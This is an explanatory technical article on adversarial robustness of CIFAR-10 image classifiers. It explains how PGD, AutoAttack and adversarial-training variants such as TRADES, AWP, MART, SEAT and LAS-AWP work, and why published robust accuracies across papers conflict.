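# Why robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 are hard to compare across papers

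## What does a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 measure?

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that an image classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has made small, deliberate changes to each one. It is the main measure used in research on robust training, which aims to produce neural networks that withstand such changes. Papers usually report it next to the clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the same network labels correctly.

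Most of these papers use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes that do not overlap (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 6,000 images in each. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. With 10,000 test images, one image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, and a claimed gain of half a percentage point amounts to 50 images.

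Ordinary classification of CIFAR-10 images is nearly solved, but robust classification is far from solved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a clean accuracy of 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. For the 98 CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, it calculates a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. These entries were published between 2018 and 2024, and the most robust network among them reaches a robust accuracy of 75.28%.

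### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as a natural one but that a network gets wrong. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network in the ordinary way on images of handwritten digits. It labelled 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple attack that changed each image in a single step.

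How far accuracy falls depends on how much the attacker may change the image, so any robust accuracy assumes a threat model, which is the set of allowed changes. The usual threat model on CIFAR-10 lets each colour value move by at most a radius ε, normally 8/255. The radius is written as a fraction because colour values are usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before they enter the network. On the original scale of 0 to 255, the limit is 8 steps up or down, about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. Some papers, including that of Mądry and colleagues, write the same limit as ε = 8. All 3,072 values in an image may change at once and independently. Even if only whole numbers are counted, each value has up to 17 options, so an image has up to 17^3072 allowed versions, a number with 3,780 digits.

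The attacker in this setting also knows the network completely, weights included. Researchers call this a white-box attack.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that the usual limits on attacks are meant to be small enough to keep an image's true label the same, so that an altered picture of a frog still shows a frog. This seems to hold for most images, but not all. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested people on attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images levels off near 90%. The remaining tenth or so no longer fit their original labels. The study was small, but it suggests that a robust accuracy of 75% should be compared with a ceiling of roughly 90%, not 100%.

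### Why the published figure is an upper bound

Write $f_\theta(x)_c$ for the score that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to class $c$ on image $x$. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the robust accuracy is

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{c} f_\theta(x_i+\delta)_c=y_i\ \text{ for every allowed } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\Big].$$

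Here $\delta$ is the list of changes to the image, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest single change in that list, and the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The network must answer correctly for every allowed $\delta$, so an image counts as a failure if even one of them causes a wrong answer. This makes robust accuracy a much harsher measure than accuracy on images with random noise.

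Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for networks of the size in use. Most of these networks are built from ReLU units, which pass a positive input through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit is therefore in one of two states, and an exact check may have to go through the combinations of states, whose number can double with each added unit. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete, according to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). This means that no efficient general method exists unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that finding the worst change is NP-hard even when the allowed changes form a box of values, as they do on CIFAR-10. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better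 Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that, in practice, current verification programs cannot certify networks trained on attacked images in a reasonable time.

Researchers run an attack instead, that is, a search for a harmful change. A successful search settles the matter for that image, because one harmful change is enough to show that the network is not robust there. An unsuccessful search settles nothing, since a harmful change may exist that the attack missed. The accuracy that remains under attack is therefore an upper bound:

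$$\text{accuracy under attack}=R(\theta)+s,\qquad s\ge 0,$$

where $s$ is the share of test images on which a harmful change exists and the attack did not find it. A weaker attack misses more of them. It follows that a weaker attack yields a higher published number.

In an early example, Mądry and colleagues attacked a single trained CIFAR-10 network in several ways, always with the limit of 8. A one-step attack left 56.1% accuracy, a seven-step attack 50.0%, and a twenty-step attack 45.8%. The network's true robust accuracy was therefore at most 45.8%, so reporting only the one-step result would have overstated it by more than ten points.

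The slack $s$ matters even more in a comparison of two networks, A and B. The difference between their published figures equals the true difference in robustness plus the difference in slack, $s_A-s_B$. If the attack works less well on A, A can have the higher published figure without being more robust. Running the same attack on both networks does not fix this, because an attack may find nearly all harmful changes on one network and miss many on another.

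### Certified accuracy, a bound from below

Another line of research uses a verifier, which tries to prove for each image that no allowed change can alter the network's answer. One method that needs little compute tracks, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each unit could take over all allowed inputs. If the lowest possible score of the correct class still exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the proof is complete. However, the ranges widen from layer to layer and often become too wide to prove anything, even where the network is robust. The share of images with a completed proof, called the certified accuracy, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

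Knowing both bounds sometimes locates the true value closely. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a network specifically so that a verifier could handle it. At 8/255, its certified accuracy was 35.84% and its accuracy under attack was 36.69%, so its robust accuracy must lie between the two, a range of 0.85 points.

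Its teacher network, which they had trained on attacked images in the usual way, had a higher accuracy under attack, 41.99%, but the verifier proved nothing for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. Strictly speaking, the teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about zero to 41.99%. Croce and colleagues argue that upper bounds from good attacks are typically much tighter than certified lower bounds, so they leave certified bounds out of their leaderboard. This is a sensible practical choice, but it means that trusting a published robust accuracy requires trusting the attack. Insisting on proof would also mean much lower accuracies. The highest certified accuracy at 8/255 that Melis and colleagues list is 40.39%, compared with the 75.28% that the leading network on RobustBench keeps under attack.

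### One step of an attack, and training against it

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, a number $L(\theta,x,y)$ that is small when the network gives the correct class $y$ a high probability and large when it does not. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. The attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image. A single step turns the current image $x^{t}$ into

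$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each of the 3,072 values, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every value by the same amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range.

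For example, with a limit of 8 and a step size of 2, a colour value that was 100 in the original image can rise to at most 108. If it is at 107 and the sign is positive, the step moves it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the allowed range and repeats the step $k$ times, hence the name PGD-k. More steps generally help because the gradient describes the loss only near the current image, so it has to be recomputed after each step. The one-step attack in the example above, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full size ε.

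Adversarial training builds this search into the training of the network. Mądry and colleagues state its aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner problem is to find the allowed change that raises the network's loss most on a given image. The outer problem is to find the weights that minimize the average of this worst loss over the data, written $\mathbb{E}$. In practice, the program alternates between the two. For each small batch of training images, it runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary training data. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10. Ten steps are now common, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with ten steps takes nine times as much computation as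 an ordinary one.

The inner maximum is as hard to find exactly as the robust accuracy itself, so PGD only approximates it, and training lowers an underestimate of the worst loss. This can go badly wrong when the training attack is too weak. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step examples with a large ε adapted to those particular examples and had no robustness against PGD. Testing with the training attack can therefore overstate a network's robustness, so a separate, stronger test is necessary. The usual one is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it.

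### The networks behind the numbers

Papers in this literature often use two kinds of network, ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet (WRN). ResNet-18 is a residual network with 18 layers. In a residual network, blocks of layers add their output to their input instead of replacing the input, which makes deep networks easier to train. A WRN has the same basic design with more channels in each layer. The numbers in its name give its depth and width, so WRN-34-10 has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic version.

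Widening a network adds more parameters (adjustable weights) than deepening it by the same factor. Among the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, WRN-28-4 has 6 million parameters, and WRN-28-12, which is three times as wide, has 53 million. WRN-82-4, which is nearly three times as deep as WRN-28-4, has only 20 million. ResNet-18 is towards the small end of this range, WRN-34-10 is several times larger, and the record results come from networks such as WRN-94-16. Accuracy differs between networks even without an attacker. Bunzel reports a clean accuracy of 93.02% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and 96.0% for WRN-28-10.

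### Where two published numbers can part ways

Suppose one paper reports 52% for its method and another reports 54% for a rival. *ROBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) repeats the cliché of the field that "no two papers report the same statistics for the same attack", model and images, and adds that papers rarely specify the attack's parameters. The choice of attack is therefore an obvious possible cause of the two-point gap. Other details of the evaluation could also contribute, such as the version of the attack, the number of test images and the scale of the colour values. Some networks take inputs from −1 to 1, and on that scale a change of 8/255 is only half as large as on a scale from 0 to 1. Such differences change the slack $s$ without changing the network.

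Other differences change the network itself but may still have nothing to do with the method the paper proposes. One team may have used a larger model, or training images beyond the 50,000 that CIFAR-10 provides. Training settings may also differ, such as the learning-rate schedule, the weight decay and the number of passes through the data. Robustness can rise and fall during training, so the result also depends on which checkpoint, or saved state of the weights, the team tests. Some of the gap may be chance, because running the same code with different random seeds produces different networks.

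## What are MART, SEAT and LAS-AWP, and what numbers have been published for them?

MART, SEAT and LAS-AWP are modified forms of adversarial training. MART (2020) changes the training loss to a variant of the one in TRADES. SEAT (2022) averages the weights that a network passes through during training. LAS-AWP (2022) changes the attack that produces the training images, adding a learned attack to a method called AWP.

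In the formulas below, $x$ is an unaltered image, $y$ is its correct label and $x'$ is an attacked version of $x$. A network with weights $\theta$ converts its scores into probabilities, and $p_k(x)$ is the probability it assigns to class $k$ for image $x$. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y(x)$.

### TRADES: a penalty on changed predictions

A network under attack may get an image wrong even before the attack, or it may get the image right so narrowly that an allowed change pushes it into another class. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) calls the share of images in the first group the natural error and the share in the second the boundary error. The two add up to the robust error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy. The paper's WRN-34-10, for example, had a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy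 of 56.61% under a 20-step PGD attack, so its natural error was 15.08% and its boundary error was at least 28.31%.

TRADES has one term in its loss for each kind of error:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}}=-\log p_y(x)+\beta\,\max_{x'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's prediction, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$. This measures the difference between two lists of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. If a network is 90% sure that a picture shows a frog, an attack lowers this to 60%, and all the other classes are counted as one, the divergence is about 0.23.

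Each training step first adds a very small amount of random noise to the image. Without the noise, the two predictions would be identical and the divergence would be at its minimum, where its gradient is zero, so the attack would have no direction to follow. PGD then takes ten steps that increase the divergence, and the program updates the weights to reduce the sum of both terms. The penalty does not involve the correct label, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images.

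The factor $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. With $\beta=1$, the WRN-34-10 of Zhang and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 88.64% and an accuracy of 49.14% under the 20-step attack. With $\beta=6$, its clean accuracy fell to 84.92% and its accuracy under attack rose to 56.61%. A result labelled "TRADES" is therefore hard to interpret without the value of $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues measured these robust accuracies before AutoAttack existed, using PGD with a radius of 0.031, slightly less than 8/255.

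### AWP: attacking the weights as well

Adversarially trained networks do much worse on test images than on training images. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18, for 200 passes through the data. Under attack, its accuracy was 84% on the training images and 43% on the test images. They found that this gap was smaller in networks with a flatter loss, meaning one that rises less when the weights change slightly.

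Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) tries to produce flatness directly. It looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a harmful nudge $v$ to the weights themselves:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i).$$

The subscript $l$ denotes a layer of the network. The nudge to each layer may be at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the size of that layer's weights, and Wu and colleagues used 0.5% for their main results. The limit has to be relative because the absolute size of a layer's weights has little meaning. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the output unchanged.

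For each batch, the program first attacks the images with ten steps of PGD. It then takes one gradient step $v$ on the weights $\theta$ to increase the average loss over the whole batch. Next it computes the training gradient at $\theta+v$ and applies the resulting update to the original $\theta$. This adds about 8% to the training time.

The benefit of AWP depends on the direction of the nudge. When Wu and colleagues nudged the weights in random directions, test robustness hardly changed for nudges up to 30% of the size of the weights, and it fell for nudges of about 60% or more. This somewhat weakens their theoretical argument for AWP, which starts from a bound on the test loss that involves random nudges. If the bound explained the benefit, random nudges should help too. The experimental case is stronger, since AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack for every method they combined it with.

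AWP is thus an add-on to other methods. AT-AWP combines it with plain adversarial training, TRADES-AWP with TRADES, and MART-AWP with MART. Their accuracies differ by up to two points, so the label "AWP" alone is ambiguous.

### MART: more weight on images the network gets wrong

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) introduced MART in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. As the title suggests, they argue that training should treat images differently if the network gets them wrong even without an attack. The loss is

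$$L_{\text{MART}}=-\log p_y(x')-\log\!\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\Big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big).$$

The first term is cross-entropy, as in plain adversarial training. MART computes it on the attacked image, while TRADES uses the unaltered one.

The second term is a margin term, which penalizes the network for giving a high probability to a wrong class. Suppose the network gives an attacked picture of a frog a 50% probability of being a frog. If it gives "deer" 40%, the margin term is about 0.51. If the remaining 50% is spread evenly over the nine other classes, the term is only about 0.06. Cross-entropy alone is the same in both cases, although the network is much closer to a mistake in the first.

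The last term is the TRADES penalty multiplied by $1-p_y(x)$, the total probability the network assigns to the wrong classes for the unaltered image. This factor is 0.1 for an image whose correct class gets 90% probability and 0.7 for one whose correct class gets 30%, so the same shift in prediction counts seven times as much for the second image. Because the factor changes gradually, images that are classified correctly but with low confidence also receive extra weight.

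Wang and colleagues released three networks trained on CIFAR-10 with MART: a ResNet-18, a WRN-34-10 and a WRN-28-10. The WRN-28-10 was also trained on 500,000 unlabelled images, ten times the number in the CIFAR-10 training set. All three can correctly be called "MART", but a comparison between the WRN-28-10 and a method that uses only the standard training images would mostly reflect the difference in data.

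### SEAT: an average of past weights

Training changes the weights many thousands of times, and most methods keep only one of the resulting states. Self-Ensemble Adversarial Training (SEAT), which Wang and Wang (2022) describe in *Self-Ensemble Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness*, keeps a running average of all of them. After training step $t$, the average $\tilde\theta$ becomes

$$\tilde\theta\leftarrow\tau_t\,\tilde\theta+(1-\tau_t)\,\theta_t,\qquad \tau_t=\min\!\Big(\tau,\ \frac{t}{t+c}\Big).$$

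For example, with $\tau=0.999$, each step contributes a thousandth of the new average, and the influence of a past state halves about every 693 steps. The fraction $t/(t+c)$ keeps $\tau_t$ low at first, so the nearly random weights from the beginning of training quickly lose their influence on the average. With $c=10$, the fraction would reach 0.999 after 9,990 steps.

The rest of the algorithm is plain adversarial training with cross-entropy. PGD attacks the current weights $\theta_t$, not the average, and the average has no influence on the next update. SEAT therefore changes only which weights are tested at the end. It adds very little time. Wang and Wang measured 273 minutes for a ResNet-18 with SEAT and 272 minutes without it.

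The word "ensemble" usually refers to several networks whose predictions a program averages. Averaging weights is a different operation, but the two are mathematically related. Let $b_t$ be the share of step $t$ in the average, so that $\tilde\theta=\sum_t b_t\theta_t$ and the shares add up to 1. If the states are close together, the output of each is approximately

$$f_{\theta_t}(x)\approx f_{\tilde\theta}(x)+(\theta_t-\tilde\theta)^{\top}\nabla_\theta f_{\tilde\theta}(x).$$

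Averaging over $t$ with the same shares $b_t$ makes the last term vanish, because $\sum_t b_t(\theta_t-\tilde\theta)=0$. The averaged network then gives nearly the same outputs as an ensemble of all the past networks, but only one network has to be run. An ensemble that counts every past network equally uses different shares, so the term does not vanish.

Wang and Wang also tested ordinary ensembles on ResNet-18. One that combined TRADES, MART and two weaker methods had 46.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, lower than TRADES or MART alone. An ensemble of five TRADES networks with different values of $\beta$ reached 49.20%, and SEAT reached 51.30%. These results are not fully comparable, because SEAT used a gradually decreasing learning rate and loses most of its gain without it.

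SEAT can also be combined with other losses. With MART's loss, ResNet-18 reached 51.70% under AutoAttack, 0.40 points more than SEAT alone, but its clean accuracy fell from 83.70% to 78.94%.

### Another method called SEAT

Later in 2022, Li and Yu used the same abbreviation in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* for a method with a different purpose. They wanted to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by attacking each training image in a single step. Plain one-step training failed in their experiments. A network trained with FGSM had 78.4% accuracy against FGSM but 0% against AutoAttack.

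A one-step attack works well only if the loss changes roughly in a straight line as the image changes. Li and Yu therefore add a penalty on departures from a straight line:

$$J=\lambda\,\Big|\max_{\delta}L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_xL(x)\Big|,\qquad\lambda=0.5.$$

The last two terms inside the bars subtract the value predicted by a linear approximation around the unaltered image. If the approximation is exact, the penalty is zero. An optional technique called flooding limits overfitting by keeping the training loss from falling below a chosen level. The method does not average weights.

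The two SEAT methods are easy to confuse because their headline numbers are close. Li and Yu report 50.9% for the version with flooding on PreAct ResNet-18, under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, while Wang and Wang report 51.30% on ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. Li and Yu's single-step method reaches only 45.8% under AutoAttack. Its strength is speed, since 30 passes through the data at 1.5 minutes each take about 3% of the time TRADES needed in the same study. From here on, "SEAT" means the weight-averaging method unless the text says otherwise.

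### LAS-AWP: a second network that chooses the attack

Adversarial training normally uses one fixed attack for every training image, for example ten PGD steps of size 2 within a radius of 8. In *LAS-AT* (adversarial training with a learnable attack strategy), Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use a second network to choose these settings. This strategy network, built on a ResNet-18, takes an image and outputs probabilities for different values of the radius, step size and number of steps. The program draws a setting from these probabilities, attacks the image with it and trains the target network, which will later be tested, on the result.

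The radius can range from 3 to 15, the step size from 1 to 6, and the number of steps from 3 to 15. If only whole numbers are allowed, there are 1,014 combinations. The target network can therefore be trained on perturbations nearly twice as large as those in the test, where the radius is always 8.

Three quantities guide the strategy network, whose own weights are $\varphi$. The first is the target network's loss on the attacked image:

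$$L_1=L(\theta,\,x',\,y).$$

To obtain the other two, the program calculates what the target network's weights would be after one training step on that image, $\hat\theta=\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta L_1$. It then examines this updated network:

$$L_2=-L(\hat\theta,\,x'_{\text{fixed}},\,y),\qquad L_3=-L(\hat\theta,\,x,\,y).$$

Here $x'_{\text{fixed}}$ is the image after a standard attack on the updated network, such as PGD with radius 8 and ten steps of size 2. $L_2$ is high if the training step has left the target network robust to the standard attack, and $L_3$ is high if it has left the network accurate on the unaltered image. The strategy network maximizes the expected value of

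$$L_1+2L_2+4L_3,$$

while the target network minimizes $L_1$ alone. With $L_1$ by itself, the strategy network would simply look for the most damaging attack. The other two terms also reward attacks from which the target network learns something useful.

Jia and colleagues cannot differentiate through a discrete choice, such as seven steps or eight, so they use REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. It draws a setting, calculates the combined score, and adjusts $\varphi$ in proportion to the score times the gradient of the log-probability of the drawn setting, which makes high-scoring settings more likely. To save time, they update the strategy network only once for every 40 updates of the target network. The paper words this the other way round, but only this reading fits its training times, which fall from 1,378 minutes with an interval of 1 to 365 minutes with an interval of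 40. Plain adversarial training took 261 minutes.

The strategy network used every radius in the range at the start of training, but a few large values dominated towards the end. This makes the benefit harder to attribute, because LAS both adapts the attack to each image and uses a larger radius than the usual recipe for much of the training. LAS did outperform random search and two automatic search methods when Jia and colleagues ran them over the same range of settings. They also tested the three terms separately on ResNet-18, where accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.06% with $L_1$ alone and 49.89% with all three.

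LAS is also an addition to other methods. It is called LAS-PGD-AT when added to plain adversarial training, LAS-TRADES when added to TRADES, and LAS-AWP when added to AWP. Jia and colleagues do not specify which variant of AWP they used for LAS-AWP, but it was probably AT-AWP. Their AWP baseline has a clean accuracy of 85.57% and an accuracy of 58.13% under PGD-20, which is closer to what Wu and colleagues had reported for AT-AWP (85.57% and 58.14%) than for TRADES-AWP (85.36% and 59.27%).

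### The published AutoAttack results

The table lists the CIFAR-10 results published in the papers, all with a radius of 8/255. PGD-AT is plain adversarial training and is a baseline in all four papers. RST trains with the TRADES loss on additional unlabelled images.

| Method | Source | Network | Extra data | Clean (%) | AA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | Wu and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 86.07 | 52.60 |
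| PGD-AT | Jia and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 85.17 | 51.69 |
| PGD-AT | Wang and Wang | WRN-32-10 | none | 87.32 | 48.17 |
| PGD-AT | Wang and Wang | ResNet-18 | none | 84.32 | 44.37 |
| PGD-AT | Li and Yu | PreAct ResNet-18 | none | 78.0 | 43.4 |
| TRADES | Wu and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.65 | 53.08 |
| TRADES | Jia and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 85.72 | 53.40 |
| TRADES | Wang and Wang | WRN-32-10 | none | 85.11 | 52.19 |
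| TRADES | Wang and Wang | ResNet-18 | none | 83.91 | 48.20 |
| TRADES | Li and Yu | PreAct ResNet-18 | none | 81.0 | 46.4 |
| AT-AWP | Wu and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 85.57 | 54.04 |
| AWP, variant not named | Jia and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 85.57 | 53.90 |
| TRADES-AWP | Wu and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 85.36 | 56.17 |
| MART | Wu and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.17 | 51.10 |
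| MART | Jia and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.17 | 51.10 |
| MART | Wang and Wang | WRN-32-10 | none | 84.26 | 50.20 |
| MART | Wang and Wang | ResNet-18 | none | 83.12 | 48.13 |
| MART-AWP | Wu and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.43 | 54.23 |
| SEAT (averaging) | Wang and Wang | WRN-32-10 | none | 86.44 | 55.67 |
| SEAT (averaging) | Wang and Wang | ResNet-18 | none | 83.70 | 51.30 |
| SEAT (single-step) | Li and Yu | PreAct ResNet-18 | none | 79.4 | 44.3 |
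| SEAT (single-step) with flooding | Li and Yu | PreAct ResNet-18 | none | 78.9 | 45.8 |
| LAS-PGD-AT | Jia and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 86.23 | 53.58 |
| LAS-TRADES | Jia and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 85.24 | 54.15 |
| LAS-AWP | Jia and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 87.74 | 55.52 |
| LAS-AWP | Jia and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | none | 85.66 | 57.61 |
| RST | Wu and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | unlabelled images | 89.69 | 59.53 |

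Some of these entries are not independent measurements. The two results for MART on WRN-34-10 agree to the last digit in clean accuracy and under AutoAttack, PGD-20 and one other attack. Two separately trained networks would almost never match this closely, so either both teams tested the same saved network or Jia and colleagues reused the earlier figures. The 51.10% often quoted for MART is therefore probably one measurement that appears in two papers. RST's 59.53% likewise appears on RobustBench, where the network is listed as Carmon2019Unlabeled.

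### Which disagreements need explaining

Published results differ most for the baseline, plain adversarial training, whose robust accuracy is reported as 52.60%, 51.69% or 48.17% on wide networks of nearly the same size. This 4.43-point spread is larger than the gain from adding AWP or LAS to any method in the table.

Papers even disagree on whether MART improves on plain adversarial training. On wide networks, MART is 1.50 points below plain adversarial training according to Wu and colleagues and 0.59 points below according to Jia and colleagues, but 2.03 points above it according to Wang and Wang. Unfamiliarity with MART probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since Yisen Wang, the first author of the MART paper, also co-wrote the AWP and SEAT papers.

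SEAT and LAS-AWP pose a similar problem. Their accuracies on wide networks are almost equal, 55.67% and 55.52%, but SEAT gains 7.50 points over the baseline in its own paper, while LAS-AWP gains only 3.83 over the baseline in its paper. Judging which method helps more therefore requires deciding which baseline to trust.

LAS-AWP has the highest accuracy of the methods that Jia and colleagues compare on WRN-34-10, but they leave out TRADES-AWP. Wu and colleagues had already reported 56.17% under AutoAttack for TRADES-AWP on the same type of network, 0.65 points more than LAS-AWP. Under PGD-20, LAS-AWP leads by 0.89 points. Moving LAS-AWP from WRN-34-10 to WRN-70-16 raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.09 points but lowered its clean accuracy by 2.08 points, which is puzzling because larger networks usually do better on unaltered images as well.

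AT-AWP has two AutoAttack results, 54.04% and 53.90%, with identical clean accuracy. If both come from the same saved network, as the other matching figures suggest, the same test produced results that differ by 14 images.

The AutoAttack results for SEAT also conflict with other figures in the same paper. Wang and Wang list APGD-T, a targeted form of PGD, as a component of AutoAttack, so accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be higher than accuracy under APGD-T alone. Yet for ResNet-18 they report 51.30% under AutoAttack versus 50.88% under APGD-T, and for WRN-32-10 they report 55.67% versus 55.06%. The lower figure in each pair is the tighter upper bound on SEAT's robust accuracy. At 55.06%, SEAT would rank below LAS-AWP.

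## How much does the choice of attack change the number?

Changing only the attack can lower a network's measured robust accuracy by less than one percentage point or by almost 90. For adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, replacing PGD-20 with AutoAttack usually lowers it by two to five points. The drop is much larger for some methods, enough to reverse rankings.

AutoAttack accuracy is now the main metric in robustness benchmarks (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026), but PGD results are still common. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo et al., 2026) reports both. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses only PGD-20 to measure the robustness of small networks that classify pictures of clothing.

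### Why PGD with a fixed step size can fail

A PGD attack needs a step size, a number of steps and a loss to increase. Croce and Hein found that the usual choices can leave the attack well short of the worst allowed change. They ran 1,000 steps of PGD with seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on networks from Mądry and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues. The loss stopped rising after a few iterations except with very small steps, which gave no better results in the end. Croce and Hein's variant, Auto-PGD, reached a higher loss on the same networks, so the plateau was not the maximum. A plateau is easily mistaken for convergence. Durgule, for instance, justifies the limit of 20 steps by noting that the loss levelled off before the last step.

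The choice of loss usually matters more than the step size. PGD normally increases the cross-entropy, which depends on the network's logits, the raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ that it gives to the $K$ classes. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. For an image with correct class $y$, PGD follows the gradient

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big).$$

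Each wrong class $i$ contributes to the gradient a direction that raises its own logit relative to the correct one, weighted by its probability $p_i$. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, all these weights are close to zero. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so small entries would not stop the attack in exact arithmetic. But a computer can round a small entry to zero, which has no sign, and the attack then leaves that colour value unchanged.

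A network with three classes might give an image the logits (3, 2, 0), where the first class is correct. The probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035. The last two are the weights of the wrong classes in the gradient, and PGD works normally. Multiplying all the network's logits by 100 doesn't change the order of the classes for any image, so the network makes the same decisions and is exactly as robust as before. But the two weights are now about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and 5 × 10⁻¹³¹. Networks usually run in single precision, where numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ lose digits and numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ become zero. The smaller weight therefore becomes zero, the larger one keeps two digits at best, and the gradient is almost zero.

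Croce and Hein found this problem in a ResNet-18 that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Almost every gradient entry was zero, and PGD on the cross-entropy had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much more successful. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) likewise shows that accuracy under PGD changes markedly when a network's logits are multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000.

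Rescaling the logits changes the direction of the gradient as well as its size. With logits of (3, 2, 0), the second class has 7.4 times the weight of the third. If the logits are ten times as large, the ratio is about 500 million, and the attack pushes almost entirely towards the second class. If they are a tenth as large, the ratio is only 1.2, and the attack splits its push between the two wrong classes.

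### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Auto-PGD (APGD) deals with the step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, which is 16 on the scale of 0 to 255 and spans the whole allowed range. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, which keeps the attack from changing course too abruptly. At set checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

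- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not increased since then.

At the first checkpoint, for example, APGD halves the step size if 16 or fewer of the 22 steps raised the loss. The second condition detects runs that cycle, with many small rises in the loss followed by a large fall. After a halving, APGD continues from the altered image with the highest loss so far. The large early steps explore the allowed range, and the smaller later steps refine the best result. The user chooses only the total number of steps.

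The remaining problem is the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein replace it in one of their two versions of APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

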